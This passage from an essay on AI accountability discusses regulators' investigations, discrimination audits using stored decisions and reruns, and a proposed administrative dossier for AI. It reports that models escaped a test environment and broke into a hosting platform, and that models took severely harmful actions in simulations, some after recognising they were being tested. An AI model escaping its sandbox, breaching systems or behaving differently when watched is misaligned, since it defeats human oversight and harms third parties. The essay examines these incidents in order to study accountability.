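In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In October, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios reported (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Axios's source said each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports*). On 26 October, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

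The European Commission's AI Office sent both companies formal requests for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said its requests to AI developers covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December and that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers dispute whether it covers incidents during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a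 failure to assess risks during internal research.

The companies could answer most of these questions from their logs, contracts, test reports and security settings. The FTC's interest in marketing suggests it may compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. None of the reported topics requires settling whether Mythos 5 really mistook the internet for a simulation.

### Discrimination in stored decisions

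Some complaints do concern the cause of an output. Suppose a lender's software decides loan applications automatically, and a woman who was refused suspects that her sex counted against her. The refusal would look the same either way, even to a loan officer who saw it on a screen, so the lender's stored decisions are more useful evidence.

| Income | Men who applied | Men approved | Women who applied | Women approved |
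|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| Lower | 1,000 | 400 (40%) | 1,600 | 640 (40%) |
| All | 2,000 | 1,200 (60%) | 2,000 | 960 (48%) |

The lender approved 60% of men and 48% of women, with 2,000 applicants in each group. The gap of 12 percentage points is about 7.6 times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Within each income group, though, the lender approved men and women at the same rate. The overall gap arises because more of the women had lower incomes. That gap may be lawful under rules that prohibit only treating people differently because of their sex. Other rules also cover neutral criteria that disadvantage one sex without good reason, and under those the lender would have to justify its use of income. The analyst also needs to justify holding income constant, because income may itself reflect earlier discrimination.

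Suppose a second lender has the same totals, but women do worse than men on the same income. If the application form includes sex, an investigator can rerun all 4,000 applications with only that entry changed, much as Doshi-Velez and colleagues proposed for race. If the form doesn't ask for sex, the investigator can't run this test, but another input could have a similar effect. The investigator might rerun every application with career breaks removed and find that 250 women and 30 men move from refusal to approval, and nobody moves from approval to refusal. The approval rates would then be 60.5% for women and 61.5% for men, so the treatment of career breaks would account for nearly all of the gap.

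This pattern still doesn't establish what happened to the woman who complained. The lender refused 1,040 women, and removing career breaks changed the result for 250 of them, or 24%. Rerunning her application without any career break, many times if the system is a language model, would show whether she is one of the 250.

The archive has gaps as well. A lender may not know its applicants' ethnicity, so it can't compare approval rates between ethnic groups without collecting or estimating that information. People who were never shown an advertisement, or who gave up halfway through the form, don't appear among the decisions. If an employer's software recommends vacancies only to certain people, the records of those who applied could look fair.

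### When evidence about the internals helps

Reruns can test only the factors that someone thinks to change. A model with 30 yes-or-no inputs has more than a billion combinations, and a hidden rule could apply to just one of them. Suppose a developer made a benefits model refuse claimants who have a certain landlord and a certain type of contract. Changing either input alone in a sample of ordinary claims might not reveal the rule. An investigator could find signs of the combination in the program's code, its training data or measurements inside the network, and then confirm it with a rerun.

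Evidence about a model's internals would also help if the model behaves differently when it can tell that someone is testing it. A simple scoring formula can't do this, but advanced language models may. Anthropic ran into a related problem when it recreated the security incidents in simulations. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in about a third. But the newer models did so only after correctly writing that the environment was simulated, so the results don't show how they would act on a real network. A reliable way to measure whether a model had recognised the test would make such results much stronger evidence, but Anthropic's current tools are not reliable enough.

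Internal measurements are less useful for proving that a developer hid a factor deliberately. They might show that the factor exists, but emails, training instructions and design documents are better evidence of the developer's intent.

### An administrative record for AI

Public bodies often also have to give reasons that a court can review. In the United States, courts review many federal agency decisions on an administrative record, the file of evidence and reasoning behind each decision. Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that this record should also cover AI. Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 as high-impact.

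Caputo proposes a "Model and System Dossier" that would document the purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions of each AI system behind an agency's action. The proposal would also define when updating a system amounts to changing the rule the agency applies, and would require the agency to follow a new legal process in those cases. Courts would defer less to an agency's expertise and more to evidence that it had audited its AI against set standards.

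The aim is to let outsiders understand the reasons for a decision and who is responsible for it. Caputo thinks AI could also help courts and the public search large records and question an agency's assumptions, work that now requires scarce experts.

A dossier could add to agencies' paperwork. Caputo complains that agencies already spend too much effort on defensive documentation, and gives the example of a US air-pollution standard, where changing one number took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page preamble. Caputo replies that an agency could reuse one evaluation of a system across many decisions, so the work would grow more slowly than the number of decisions.

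But a dossier that serves 100,000 benefit decisions can't contain the details specific to any one of them, so it has the same limit as the hospital's validation certificate. A claimant would also need the input, the output, the version used and whatever the official saw.

It is also hard to say which updates should count as a change to the rule. Suppose an update reverses 1,500 of the 100,000 decisions, half of them in each direction. The approval rate stays the same, but 750 people lose a benefit they would have received. The test should therefore count reversed decisions and examine who is affected, as well as tracking the approval rate. If a supplier updates a hosted model without notice, the agency may be unable to apply the test.

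Filing a reasoning trace as the agency's reasons would be risky, since the trace may not reflect how the model reached its decision. An official could instead read the trace, check it against the evidence and adopt it as the agency's own justification. The court could then judge whether those reasons are good enough without knowing whether they produced the model's output. This works only if the official really reviews each case, and someone who adopts 400 sets of reasons in a day is unlikely to have done so.

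Caputo raises the more speculative possibility that courts might one day check an AI system's actual reasoning in ways that are impossible with human officials. Anthropic's investigation left uncertainty even though the company had full access to its own models, which suggests that courts shouldn't rely on such checks yet.

### Which questions need evidence about the model's processing

Evidence about a model's processing includes reruns with altered inputs as well as measurements inside the network. Many questions about responsibility require neither.

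| Question | Is evidence about the processing needed? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What did the system do? | No | Action log, checked against the affected party's records |
| Did it exceed its instructions or permissions? | No | The instructions, access settings and action log |
| Who allowed it to act without approval, and what did they know? | No | Approvals, summaries and test reports |
| Could anyone have stopped it? | No | Alerts, staffing and a test of the stop command |
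| Do results differ between groups? | No | Stored decisions and group membership |
| Did a particular attribute change this person's result? | Yes | Reruns on the preserved model |
| Would clearer instructions have prevented the action? | Yes | Repeated reruns with the instructions changed |
| Is there a factor that nobody has thought to test? | Yes | Code, training data or internal measurements, then reruns |
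| Did the model recognise that its target was real? | Yes, and the answer may stay uncertain | Traces, reruns and internal measurements together |

The claim determines which of these questions matters. If the family of the patient with the printed slip argues that the hospital should never have sent anyone home without a nurse's review, they don't need to know how the model reached 0.62. The hospital's approval of the plan, the staff's warnings and the model's known error rate could be enough. If they argue that the model gave the patient a lower score because she was a woman, they need the preserved model and her original input.
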